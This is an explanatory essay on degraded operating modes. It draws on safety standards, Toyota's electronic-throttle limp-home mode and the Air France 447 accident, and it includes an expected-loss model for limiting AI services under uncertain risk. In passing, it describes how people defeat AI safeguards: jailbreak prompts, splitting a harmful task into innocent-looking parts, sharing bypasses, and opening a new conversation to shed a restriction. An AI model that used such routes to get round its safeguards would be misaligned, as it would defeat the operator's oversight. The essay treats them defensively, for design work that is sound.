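# Degraded operating modes for AI systems under uncertain risk

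## What a degraded mode is and when it beats allowing or blocking

A degraded operating mode is a planned state in which a system keeps working with some of its functions or permissions removed. Engineers have long built such modes into cars, trains and spacecraft, mainly to cope with broken parts. AI companies now build them into chatbots and coding tools, mostly for cases where the operator (the company running the system) suspects that a request or a user is dangerous but cannot be sure.

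Someone might ask an AI system to find the exploitable flaws in a piece of network software and write code that demonstrates them. Most people who ask this maintain or test the software for a living, but a few want to break into somebody's network and can word the request identically. The operator can let the system answer in full, which helps both groups, or block the request, which stops the intruders but leaves the engineers with nothing. It can also use a degraded mode, in which the system describes the flaws and how to repair them but withholds the working attack code. Whether this is the best choice depends on how likely the harmful case is, how much the engineers lose without the code, and how much an intruder can still do with a description.

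### Terms from safety engineering

Much of the vocabulary comes from two standards. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers electronic safety systems in general, and ISO 26262 adapts it to road vehicles. A 1997 draft of the first edition of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. It defines a safe state as any state of the equipment that achieves safety, so the equipment doesn't have to be off. According to a note, equipment may pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and some safe states last only while the equipment is continuously controlled. A reactor that needs constant cooling is one example.

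Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, defines a fail-safe system as one "able to enter or remain in a safe state" when something fails. IEEE's *Fail-safe Systems* traces the idea to late nineteenth-century railway signalling, in which a broken wire or a failed relay made the signal show "stop".

Stopping after a fault suits a train, but other systems have to keep performing their function, and engineers call these fail-operational. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) reviews the automotive literature and finds that some writers expect a fail-operational system to keep full function, while others expect it to keep only enough to reach a safe state. It also finds a less common term, fail-degraded, for a system that continues with reduced performance. In automated driving, the minimal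 risk condition is the stable stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip.

Electropedia's entry for *degraded state* (2015) requires reduced performance to remain acceptable, with a limit that changes with the user's needs. If an AI product's degraded mode leaves a user with nothing useful, that mode is a block for that user.

Every degraded mode also needs a trigger and an exit condition. The trigger is the evidence that puts the system into the mode, and the exit condition is the evidence or approval that takes it out. The vocabulary volume of ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), gives a simple example of a trigger, in which a system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and switches to a safe state. This trigger can miss a fault if both sensors drift together, because the difference stays small and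 the system does not switch.

Exit conditions get less attention in this literature, though some writers reviewed by Stolte and colleagues hold that a fail-safe system should leave its safe state only after a further measure such as an external reset. A poorly chosen exit condition can cause what Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, call "flip-flopping", where a system near a boundary switches rapidly in and out of its normal mode. They suggest a minimum stay outside normal operation and hysteresis, which means the system needs stronger evidence to return to normal than it needed to leave.

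### What an operator can reduce

In an automated vehicle the options are fairly physical. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) lists restricting speed, eliminating certain manoeuvres and avoiding parts of the route. A satellite that loses power or orientation can drop into a safe mode in which, as Hawkins and colleagues describe it, it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. An AI operator has at least five things to reduce:

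- Autonomy. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. The operator can require a person's approval before the agent takes any consequential step.
- Tools. The system goes on answering questions but can no longer run commands, reach the network or write to files.
- Model capability. A less capable model answers the flagged request, an arrangement known as fallback.
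- Scope of answers. The system explains a subject in general terms and leaves out the working code, the quantities or the order of steps.
- Access. The operator restricts particular accounts, or closes a function to the public and keeps it open to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A programme of the latter sort is called trusted access.

Degraded modes differ a good deal in what they take away and what they prevent. Removing network access doesn't stop a system from writing dangerous text, and narrowing its answers does little to stop an agent from deleting files. An approval step depends on the person who approves. Hawkins and colleagues point out that people are poor at monitoring automation for long periods, and that in experiments drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering of an automated car after taking over. If a reviewer approves the fortieth request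 without reading it, the approval step hardly reduces risk but still makes the system less convenient.

Software designers have turned some of these options into a reusable pattern. The *AI Mode Switcher*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets the user or operator turn the AI component on or off while the system is running. The switch alone is binary, and CSIRO compares it to a kill switch. The intermediate options come from the parts around it: an expert who can approve or override a decision before it takes effect, a guard that activates the AI only within predefined conditions, and a mechanism that returns the system to its state before the decision. One drawback CSIRO identifies is that performance depends heavily on the non-AI components when the AI is off. A driver can still steer a car with its automation off, but a chatbot can't respond without its model, so a chatbot's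 operator has more reason to look for an option short of turning the AI off.

### Faults and suspicions

The engineering terms presuppose a fault, an assumption that often doesn't hold for AI products. Electropedia's *degraded modes* (2017), a railway entry, restricts the term to operation with faults that the designers anticipated. ISO 26262 similarly covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics and does not address how well the electronics perform when they work as designed.

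Within that boundary, engineers can reason in detail. The guideline volume of the same standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), works through the example of an airbag. The hazard is unneeded inflation, so the safety goal is for the airbag to inflate only in a crash that requires it. A designer can meet this goal with two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, both of which must close before the bag inflates. Nobody disputes what the airbag should do, and engineers can study in advance what happens if one accelerometer fails.

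The request for attack code involves no system fault. The system reads the software correctly and writes code that works, which is dangerous if the user intends harm. The operator needs evidence about who the user is and why they want the code, which a sensor inside the machine cannot provide.

Safety standards partly address this problem. *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid's (2023) report on automated driving, describes ISO 21448, a newer automotive standard that covers hazards from the limitations of systems that work as built and from foreseeable misuse by a human operator. Under the standard, developers are meant to find the conditions that expose a system's weaknesses, handle those they find, and argue that any they haven't found are unlikely to matter. Burton and McDermid object that it gives developers no way to decide when the remaining risk is small enough. Standards address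 deliberate misuse even less fully. Voting on the third edition of the general standard closed on 13 November 2026. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) limits its binding requirements on malevolent action to the hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to separate security standards for the rest.

An AI operator therefore tends to trigger a degraded mode with a classifier, a smaller automated system that flags requests or outputs that look risky. A classifier only estimates likelihoods, and it will miss some risky cases and flag some harmless requests or users, which are called false positives. A user can also find a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, known as a bypass or jailbreak.

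An operator that worries more about missed harm than false alarms can set the classifier to flag a band of requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. This band is the safety margin, and engineers use margins in the same way. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h but treats 12 km/h as its limit because its sensors are imperfect. Its designers accept that it will stay grounded in some winds it could fly in. How wide an AI operator's margin should be, and how to handle the requests inside it, depend on expected losses.

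### The expected-loss comparison

Let p be the chance that a case is harmful, H the harm if the system serves a harmful case in full, and B the benefit to the user if the case is legitimate. Two more quantities describe the degraded mode. The lost benefit, d, is the share of a legitimate user's benefit that the mode takes away. The remaining harm, r, is the share of the possible harm that is still possible in the mode. Both run from 0 to 1. The expected losses are:

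- allowing: pH
- blocking: (1 − p)B
- degraded mode: prH + (1 − p)dB

Allowing loses only when the case is harmful, and blocking loses only when it is legitimate. The degraded mode loses a little either way.

It beats allowing when the benefit it takes from legitimate users is smaller than the harm it prevents, that is, when (1 − p)dB < p(1 − r)H. It beats blocking when the harm it lets through is smaller than the benefit it preserves, that is, when prH < (1 − p)(1 − d)B. Dividing each inequality through to isolate the odds p/(1 − p), and putting the two together, gives the range in which the degraded mode is the best of the three:

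dB / ((1 − r)H) < p/(1 − p) < (1 − d)B / (rH)

The range exists only if the left side is smaller than the right. B and H cancel from that comparison and leave d/(1 − r) < (1 − d)/r. Multiplying out gives dr < 1 − d − r + dr, or simply

d + r < 1

Suppose an operator refused a random share of all requests, say 30 percent. This would remove 30 percent of the benefit and leave 70 percent of the harm, so d + r would be exactly 1. A degraded mode is worth using only if it does better than random refusal by removing a larger share of the harm than of the benefit.

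Suppose B = 1 and H = 1000, so that one harmful case does a thousand times as much damage as one legitimate case does good. Suppose the degraded mode removes a fifth of legitimate users' benefit (d = 0.2) and leaves a tenth of the harm (r = 0.1). The lower limit on the odds is then 0.2/900, or 1 to 4,500, and the upper limit is 0.8/100, or 1 to 125. The degraded mode is therefore the best option when p is between about 1 in 4,500 and 1 in 126. An operator who could only allow or block would allow everything below about 1 in 1,000 and block everything above it.

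A blunter mode, with d = 0.6 and r = 0.5, is never the best choice. It would be best only if the odds were both above 0.0012 (0.6/500) and below 0.0008 (0.4/500), which is impossible. The table gives the expected losses of all four policies at three values of p.

| Chance of harm (p) | Allow | Block | Degraded, d = 0.2, r = 0.1 | Degraded, d = 0.6, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
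| 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.10 |
| 1 in 100 | 10.00 | 0.99 | 1.20 | 5.59 |

In the middle row, allowing and blocking cost almost the same, and a degraded mode costs about d + r times as much as either. An operator gains most from a good degraded mode in this case, but a bad one does worse than simply allowing or blocking.

H and B determine where the range lies, while its relative width depends only on d and r. The upper limit divided by the lower is (1 − d)(1 − r)/(dr), which is 36 in the example. Few operators know H very well, and a wide range helps those who don't. If the harm were 10,000 rather than 1,000, the range would move down to between about 1 in 45,000 and 1 in 1,250. A case with a 1 in 2,000 chance of harm falls inside both ranges, so the degraded mode is the right choice under either estimate. An operator who could only allow or block would allow the case under the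 lower estimate and block it under the higher.

In the example, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, so 999 of every 1,000 people the degraded mode restricts are legitimate users. This would be true even with a perfectly calibrated classifier, because a sensible operator will restrict mostly innocent people when the possible harm is very large. The size of d therefore deserves as much care as the size of r.

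### Earlier rules with a third option

Adding a third option to a yes-or-no decision is an old idea in pattern recognition. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) analyses classifiers that may decline to decide. If a wrong label carries a loss of 1 and declining carries a loss of t, the classifier should give its most likely label only when that label's probability is at least 1 − t. With two possible labels, declining can reduce the expected loss only if t is below one half.

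This rule is a special case of the expected-loss comparison. If H and B are both 1, and d and r are both t, the degraded mode has an expected loss of t whatever p is. It is then the best choice for p between t and 1 − t, and the condition d + r < 1 becomes t < 1/2. When Chow's classifier declines an item, it passes the item on without serving anybody, and the loss is the same for every item. A degraded mode still gives the user something, so its loss depends on who the user turns out to be.

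Microsoft's tenth guideline for human-AI interaction, *Scope services when in doubt*, is an early design rule for AI products. Under this rule, a system that is uncertain about the user's goals should ask for clarification or "gracefully degrade" its services. The example is an assistant that does not know whether to call Bill G. or Bill C. Answering a question takes the user a second, which is less trouble than a call to the wrong person.

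In this example, the system is unsure what the user wants. Nobody is hostile, and the user has every reason to answer the question truthfully. A companion page from Microsoft recommends that a system too uncertain to act at all fall back to an earlier technology, a simpler version of the model or a human. The pitfalls it lists apply in riskier settings with little change. A fallback may come too late or fail to address the original problem, leaving r near 1. Frequent and noticeable fallbacks disrupt the user's work and raise d.

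### What the formula leaves out

The comparison treats each case as one decision on fixed evidence, but the operator can often get more evidence. When the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000, the better degraded mode in the table has a loss of 0.30 of a user's benefit, so any check with a smaller loss that reliably shows whether the case is harmful would be better. Microsoft's clarifying question is one such check, although it is less reliable against intruders, who will lie about their purpose.

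Slower checks, such as a human review of an account, take hours or days. In the meantime, a degraded mode can keep the user working and let further evidence accumulate, whereas a block tends to cut that evidence off. The mode needs an exit condition, because otherwise a restriction that made sense for an afternoon becomes permanent by default, and the legitimate user continues to incur d with nobody reviewing the case.

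The formula fits irreversible harm badly because it uses expected loss, which makes a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 equal to a certain loss of 1. Averaging over many cases is reasonable when an operator can undo a mistake, with a refund or the kind of rollback that CSIRO describes. If nobody can undo the harm, an operator has grounds to cap prH and refuse any mode that exceeds the cap, however large B is.

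The number r is also an average, so a value of 0.1 may mean that every harmful user can do a tenth of the damage, or that one harmful user in ten can do all of it. The mode limits the worst outcome only in the first case, and this difference matters more when harm is permanent.

In the formula, the only loss from blocking is the benefit that legitimate users miss. That is roughly true of a chatbot that declines to write code, but not of equipment that stays safe only under continuous control, the situation in the note from IEC. For such equipment, the loss from blocking must also include the harm caused by stopping, which strengthens the case for a degraded mode.

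The hardest omission to correct is that people, unlike faulty sensors, can study what triggers the degraded mode and try again. For example, if r = 0.1, each harmful request has a one in ten chance of succeeding in the degraded mode. If attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and someone who tries 22 times has about a 90 percent chance. An attacker can also split a task into parts that look innocent, or find a bypass and share it, which raises r to 1 for everyone who knows the bypass. An operator that measures r only once, before release, will therefore get its lowest value.

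Legitimate users also respond to a degraded mode, and their responses change p. If half of them leave in annoyance while the attackers stay, the odds that a remaining flagged request is harmful double, and a case that was in the degraded range may move above it, where blocking is best. Attackers who find the mode useless may move to a less guarded system, which lowers p. A trusted-access programme also lowers p for the users who pass its check, so the operator can serve them in full.

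## Limp-home mode in cars with electronic throttles

Limp-home mode is probably the most familiar degraded mode. After certain engine faults, a car keeps running at reduced power so the driver can get off the road or reach a workshop. The mode matters more now that carmakers have replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle (the valve that controls how much air enters a petrol engine) with an electronic one. Toyota made this change in the Camry from the 2002 model year. In an electronic throttle, sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the valve, and an electric motor moves it.

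The mechanical arrangement used return springs as a simple fail-safe. Since 1972 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required the throttle to return to idle when the driver releases the pedal or when part of the control system is disconnected. In vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), this must happen within one second.

A spring is little help if the computer misreads the pedal and the motor holds the valve open. Cutting the engine at the first sign of trouble would remove that danger, but losing power in fast traffic is also dangerous. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2019) lists both uncontrolled propulsion and stalling among the hazards. NASA's 2011 study of Toyota's electronic throttles, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration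 (NHTSA)*, describes their fail-safe modes as a balance between stranding the vehicle and allowing it to move.

### The three levels of E-Gas

Audi, BMW, Porsche, VW and Daimler found that their systems for monitoring the engine were almost the same. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), they agreed on a standard version that other carmakers and suppliers could use without legal or patent worries. The standard, E-Gas, divides the work into three levels, which an engineer's guide, *EGAS Architecture Concept*, sets out:

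- Level 1 runs the engine. It reads the pedal, moves the throttle and checks its own sensors and motor for faults.
- Level 2 checks what level 1 is doing. In an engine this mostly means torque, or turning force: level 2 calculates how much torque the pedal position justifies, compares it with the torque the engine is producing, and triggers a reaction if there is too much.
- Level 3 checks the computer. A separate monitoring chip sends the main processor test questions, and wrong answers lead to a reaction that does not depend on the main processor.

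Level 2 usually runs on the same processor as level 1, so a damaged processor could produce the wrong torque and then fail to detect the error. Level 3 covers that case with a separate chip. The chip doesn't have to calculate anything about the engine, which helps designers follow the E-Gas guideline that this monitoring be robust and simple. Another guideline requires a test of the backup shutoff paths in every driving cycle, because an unused shutoff can fail unnoticed.

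The E-Gas guidelines also recommend staged responses, so that a minor error does not stop the car. They allow designers to stop the engine, which corresponds to blocking in the expected-loss comparison, only when no other controllable reaction is available.

### One fault, from detection to repair

In Toyota's system, the accelerator pedal has two sensors whose outputs normally differ by a fixed offset, so a disturbance that pushes both to the same voltage does not produce a valid pair of readings.

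E-Gas first treats the disagreement as an "assumed defect". It becomes a "confirmed defect" only if it lasts for a set time or recurs often enough, so a momentary electrical glitch doesn't slow the car. Designers define a reaction for each stage.

In Toyota's design, which NASA documented, the computer responds to a failed sensor by storing a trouble code, turning on a warning light and entering limp-home mode. It then uses the remaining sensor to control the throttle, which it limits to about 15 degrees above the idle position, or 10 degrees with some engines. If the driver presses the brake, the throttle closes, which protects against a failure of the second sensor as well. A mechanic can use the stored code to find the faulty circuit, and full power should return after the repair.

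Limp-home is one of five fail-safe modes that NASA identified in the system:

| Mode | What triggers it | What the car can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Limp home | One pedal sensor fails or the two disagree | Drive on limited throttle |
| Engine at idle | The computer cannot trust either pedal sensor | Creep, with power braking and steering |
| Throttle motor off | A throttle sensor or the motor fails | Drive slowly, with springs holding the throttle 6.5 degrees open |
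| Idle fuel cut | The engine exceeds 2,500 rpm with the pedal released | Run at limited engine speed |
| Engine off | The computer fails, or too much air enters through a throttle it cannot control | Coast |

The idle fuel cut catches faults that other checks have missed. It limits the engine by withholding fuel, so it works even if the throttle has jammed open. Fuel stops at 2,500 rpm and resumes at 1,100 rpm, and this gap, a form of hysteresis, prevents rapid switching.

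Other manufacturers make similar choices. According to one repair manual reproduced in Operation CHARM's *Accelerator Pedal Position Sensor*, the engine goes to idle after multiple pedal-sensor faults, so the car can only creep. HELLA's *Everything you need to know about the accelerator pedal sensor* lists a raised idling speed and an unresponsive pedal among the symptoms of a faulty sensor.

The 15-degree limit leaves little remaining harm (r) because the brakes can easily overcome a throttle opening that small. NHTSA showed that a 2005 Camry travelling at up to 30 mph could still decelerate at 0.25 g with the throttle 35 degrees open, even after the brakes had lost their power assistance. This took 112 pounds of force on the brake pedal, the most the federal braking standard allows in such a test. Limp-home mode limits the throttle to about 18 degrees in absolute terms, roughly half the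 opening NHTSA tested.

The lost benefit (d) depends on the journey. A driver two streets from a garage loses a few minutes, but a driver on a motorway has to get a slow car out of fast traffic. The engineers who chose the 15-degree limit could not know which driver would need the mode, so they had to set one limit for both.

### How long the car can wait

Confirming a fault takes time, during which the car may already be accelerating. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, addresses this with the fault-tolerant time interval, the shortest time from a fault to the dangerous event it could cause if no safety mechanism acts. The car must both detect the fault and react to it within that interval.

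If the throttle opens by itself in a car standing two metres behind another, and the car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared, it covers the two metres in about 1.2 seconds. If the computer takes half a second to confirm the fault and the throttle then takes a full second to close, it closes too late. NASA found that Toyota's checks detected throttle-motor faults in less than half a second, during which the throttle opened only slightly. A longer confirmation time would give fewer false alarms but leave less time to close the throttle.

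The standard also calls for a warning and degradation strategy, which specifies how the car alerts the driver and what reduced function it still provides. Becker and colleagues give examples for a generic hybrid car. If the computer receives a good pedal signal but cannot confirm it, the car may still deliver full torque, but more slowly, to give the driver more time to react to anything unexpected. If the signal is unreliable but the brakes work, the computer can limit torque. It cuts torque to zero only for faults that no milder state can handle. A single pedal-sensor fault turns on an amber light, and more serious faults trigger a red light, a chime and a message telling the driver what to do.

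Becker and colleagues also explain how a loss of power can be both a hazard and a safe state. An unannounced, uneven loss can cause a crash, but losing the same amount of power in a controlled way is safer, partly because the driver is warned and can respond.

Some systems cannot go straight to a safe state. For these, ISO 26262 provides emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps risk acceptable for a specified time until the system reaches that state. Mrovec and Harach encountered this problem in an experimental self-driving car that had to hand steering back to a driver. The car could not switch to its safe state immediately because it still had to be steered until the driver was ready.

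Whether limp-home mode counts as a safe state or as emergency operation depends partly on how long the car can reasonably stay in it. When one pedal sensor fails, the computer can no longer check the other against it. If the remaining sensor has a one in a million chance of failing in any hour, the risk is one in a million for an hour's drive to a garage, but about one in 2,500 for 400 hours of ordinary driving. Limp-home mode may be safe enough for the trip home but a poor way to run the car for a year, which is a good reason to make it inconvenient.

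### The Toyota investigation

NASA studied these modes because of a public controversy over unintended acceleration in Toyotas. By April 2010, Toyota had recalled more than 6 million vehicles in the United States, and NHTSA had fined it $16.375 million, then the legal maximum, for being slow to report a pedal defect (Congressional Research Service, 2010). Sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedal explained some incidents, and NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could explain others.

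The complaints could not establish whether Toyota's electronic throttle caused unintended acceleration. Of the 426,911 complaints that NHTSA received about all makes between 2000 and 2010, reviewers classed 9,698 as unintended acceleration, 3,054 of them in Toyota vehicles. Reports rose with publicity but did not rise consistently when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle. NASA therefore looked for faults that could open the throttle without leaving a trouble code. Its team examined more than 280,000 lines of software and tested six cars bought from owners who had complained. Strong electromagnetic interference made some engines slow down or stall but never made one accelerate.

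The team identified two hypothetical ways to get a large throttle opening without a diagnostic trouble code. The first was a software malfunction that opened the throttle while the processor otherwise behaved normally, but the team found no path in the software that led to it. The second was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal circuits that together imitated a driver pressing the pedal. Each fault had to fall within a precise range of resistance, and the two had to occur in the right order. The engineers could create this pair of faults deliberately, but they found no sign of it in the six cars or in warranty records.

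They did find a defect that undermined limp-home mode. In a pedal assembly from one owner's car, a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, had partly short-circuited the two sensor outputs. At first the car responded correctly, with a trouble code, a warning light and limited throttle. After the driver turned the ignition off and on again, the limit depended on how the driver pressed the accelerator. A quick press kept the car in limp-home mode. With a slow press, the throttle could jump by up to 14 degrees, and then open completely if the driver pushed the pedal to the floor. Pressing the brake no longer closed the throttle, but releasing the accelerator did. If somebody cleared the code or disconnected the battery, the warning light went out and stayed out while the short circuit remained.

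This defect did not explain the reported runaways, since the driver still had to press the pedal. However, it showed that a degraded mode can pass its test when it first engages and fail after a restart. The driver could get full power back without a repair, and possibly without a warning.

When the government released the study in February 2011, the U.S. Department of Transportation quoted NASA's principal engineer, Michael Kirsch, as saying that NASA had "found no evidence" that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. The study itself was more cautious, calling the electronics an unlikely cause but adding that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that such complex electronics contain no errors. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) objected that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent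 experts to determine how it and NASA reached their conclusions.

In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash that injured the driver of a 2005 Camry and killed her passenger. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a memory error could stop one software task while the rest kept running. That task controlled the throttle and ran several of the fail-safes, so its failure could disable both. Toyota denied that its software was to blame and settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. The verdict concerned liability for one crash and did not prove that the same fault caused others. Barr's criticism of the design applies regardless of how often it failed, because a monitor gives little protection if it stops together with the function it monitors.

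In 2012 NHTSA proposed requiring an override that closes the throttle whenever the driver brakes (*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Accelerator Control Systems*, 2019). NASA had observed that such an override protects against electronic, software and mechanical faults. NHTSA withdrew the proposal seven years later, in part because carmakers had widely adopted the override anyway, according to a summary of the withdrawal reproduced by GlobalSpec (2019).

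### What an AI service can copy

Limp-home mode works largely because its limit is a physical quantity. A sensor can measure throttle angle or engine speed, and a 15-degree limit is the same for every driver. An AI operator can set comparable limits on tools. An agent with no network connection cannot send data out, whatever its instructions, and engineers can verify that the connection is closed. But no instrument measures how much harm a written answer makes possible, so an operator that limits answers to general explanations has to rely on a judgement about their content that may be wrong.

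Independent enforcement is also easier to copy for an AI system's actions than for its text. A permission system outside the model can refuse to run a command, much as a fuel cut overrides a throttle. It has to act before the command runs, since the fault-tolerant time interval for deleting a file may be a fraction of a second. A classifier that checks text is less independent than it looks if it reads the same prompt as the model, because one cleverly worded prompt may mislead both. Toyota's engineers offset the two pedal signals to guard against a shared disturbance, but the equivalent offset for two language models trained on similar data is unclear.

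Telling the user about the degraded mode is technically easy. The example of cars suggests that the message should also explain what to do next. NASA noted that some drivers seemed not to know they could shift to neutral without harming the car, or that pumping the brakes could weaken them. A useful notice from an AI service would state which function is missing and how a legitimate user can get it back. An attacker who reads the same notice would learn that the safeguard has reacted, a problem carmakers don't have.

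The exit condition is harder to copy. A mechanic can replace a pedal sensor and test the new one with a voltmeter, but an AI operator has to check the user's identity and purpose, which gives weaker evidence. Operators also need to prevent accidental exits like the one NASA found in the Camry, where turning the ignition key ended limp-home mode. If a restriction applies only to one conversation, opening a new one may remove it.

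Limp-home mode does not have to withstand an opponent trying to defeat it, an advantage that an AI service cannot copy. People do sometimes interfere with engineered safeguards. Pilz, which makes safety equipment for machinery, points out that unwanted shutdowns give people in factories an incentive to tamper with safeguards, and an impatient car owner can clear a trouble code without fixing anything. But these people want to keep working or driving, and few would benefit from making the throttle stick open. The double pedal fault is improbable on the road because two parts would have to fail in a particular way by chance. NASA's engineers could produce it because they knew what they were looking for. Somebody trying to bypass an AI safeguard can search for the right combination just as deliberately.

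## Air France 447: control returned to the pilots

In cruise, an airliner's autopilot flies the aircraft, and a serious fault can return control to pilots who were only monitoring it. Unlike a driver whose car enters limp-home mode, they were not already steering and cannot pull over. The pilots of Air France flight 447 had to take over in this way on 1 June 2009, after the airspeed readings failed on their Airbus A330 over the Atlantic, en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the crew had stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died.

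### The A330's control laws

When an A330 pilot moves the sidestick, computers calculate how far to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Airbus calls the rules for this calculation control laws. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's civil aviation accident investigation agency, the BEA, describes these laws, which form a series of progressively degraded modes.

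Load factor is the force of a manoeuvre, measured in multiples of gravity. Angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Control law | What the sidestick does | What the aircraft loses at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sets the load factor in pitch and the rate of roll | Nothing: limits apply to pitch, bank, load factor, high speed and angle of attack |
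| Alternate 1 | Same as in normal law | Angle-of-attack protection, with a stall warning in its place; some other limits weaken or go |
| Alternate 2 | Sets the load factor in pitch but moves the roll surfaces directly | Automatic control of the roll rate; in the version on flight 447, called 2B, also the remaining speed protections and the display of limit speeds |
| Direct | Moves all the surfaces directly | All remaining protections, including the load-factor limit; the stall warning still works |

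In normal law, the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick all the way back, but in alternate law the same action can stall it. Pilots can hardly feel the change in pitch, because the aircraft responds to the stick almost as it did before.

The trigger on flight 447 came from the Pitot probes, three forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds derived from the probes. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers change to alternate 2. They also do so if the measured speed drops by more than 30 knots in one second. Three probes protect well against a single failure, but ice crystals can block all of them at once, usually for a minute or two.

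Giving up automatic functions is reasonable when the speed readings are unreliable. The BEA points out that an autopilot acting on a falsely low speed could move the controls in ways unsuited to the real speed. In two earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot when two readings agreed but were both wrong.

### The accident

The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 02:02 UTC, and two co-pilots remained. The less experienced one was flying from the right-hand seat, and the other was monitoring.

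At 02:10:05 the autopilot disconnected and the control law changed to alternate 2B, probably because ice crystals had blocked the airspeed probes. The automatic thrust control disconnected moments later. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The flying pilot said, "I have the controls." The aircraft was rolling to the right, and he moved the stick left and back. Within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees, and the stall warning had briefly sounded twice.

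At 02:10:16 the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds and mentioned alternate law. He began reading out the failure messages, then noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb.

The stall warning started again at 02:10:51, when the aircraft was at about 37,500 feet, and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot at the controls selected maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

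The captain returned at about 02:11:42. Within seconds the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was in a deep stall, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees and a descent rate of about 10,000 feet per minute. The warning stopped because the system treats angle-of-attack readings as invalid when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, to prevent false alarms when there is too little airflow for the sensors. About half a minute later the flying pilot pushed the nose down, which was the correct response, but as the readings became valid, the warning sounded again. The aircraft hit the sea at 02:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

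### Surprise, displays and training

The BEA asked whether another crew would have responded the same way, and it considered the surprise normal for any crew. The autopilot alarm was much more noticeable than the change in the speed display, so the pilots knew something was wrong before they knew what it was. Surprise, an unfamiliar control law and a lack of practice at high altitude could explain the flying pilot's first pull on the stick, which the investigators called "abrupt and excessive". They found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. In a simulation with no input from him, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little.

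The displays did little to help the crew diagnose the problem. A check intended to detect icing of several probes had triggered alternate law, but the pilots saw no message that their airspeeds were unreliable. Instead, they saw a list of consequences, including a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thought this might have made them worry about flying too fast. Nearly a minute into the continuous stall warning, the flying pilot said he had the impression that they had speed. He reduced thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, as a pilot would in an overspeed.

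The flight director, a pair of crossbars that shows the pilot where to steer, probably made matters worse. The bars disappear when the computers reject too many readings, and they return automatically once two sources have been valid for about a second. On flight 447 they disappeared and returned repeatedly. When they reappeared at 02:10:26, they were set to climb at 6,000 feet per minute, roughly what the aircraft was already doing, instead of holding the cruise altitude as before. Neither pilot announced the change. The investigators thought the flying pilot had likely tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing that they would keep him at cruise level.

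Engineers call this mode confusion, which means acting on an outdated belief about a system's mode. The accident also shows the danger of a weak exit condition. After the readings had agreed for only one second, the system restored guidance that the pilot might trust, even though he had not checked it or asked for it back.

The pilots never mentioned the stall warning. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning. The flying pilot may also have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been true in normal law. His colleague had mentioned alternate law, but the display showed only that protections were lost, not which ones.

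The co-pilots' training did not match these conditions. Both had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but without any failure messages. Their stall exercises took place at low altitude, and they knew the warning was coming. The BEA notes that in cruise the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the angle that sets off the stall warning, so a pilot has much less room for error than in the stall exercises.

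### Crew failure or design failure

One reading is that the degraded mode worked. The computers stopped using bad data, the aircraft remained controllable, and a stall warning sounded when it was needed. The crew failed to hold a steady pitch and did not lower the nose, the basic response to a stall. The BEA compared thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on A330s and the related A340s. In all of them the aircraft stayed within its safe flight limits, and apart from deliberate descents, altitude generally varied by no more than about a thousand feet.

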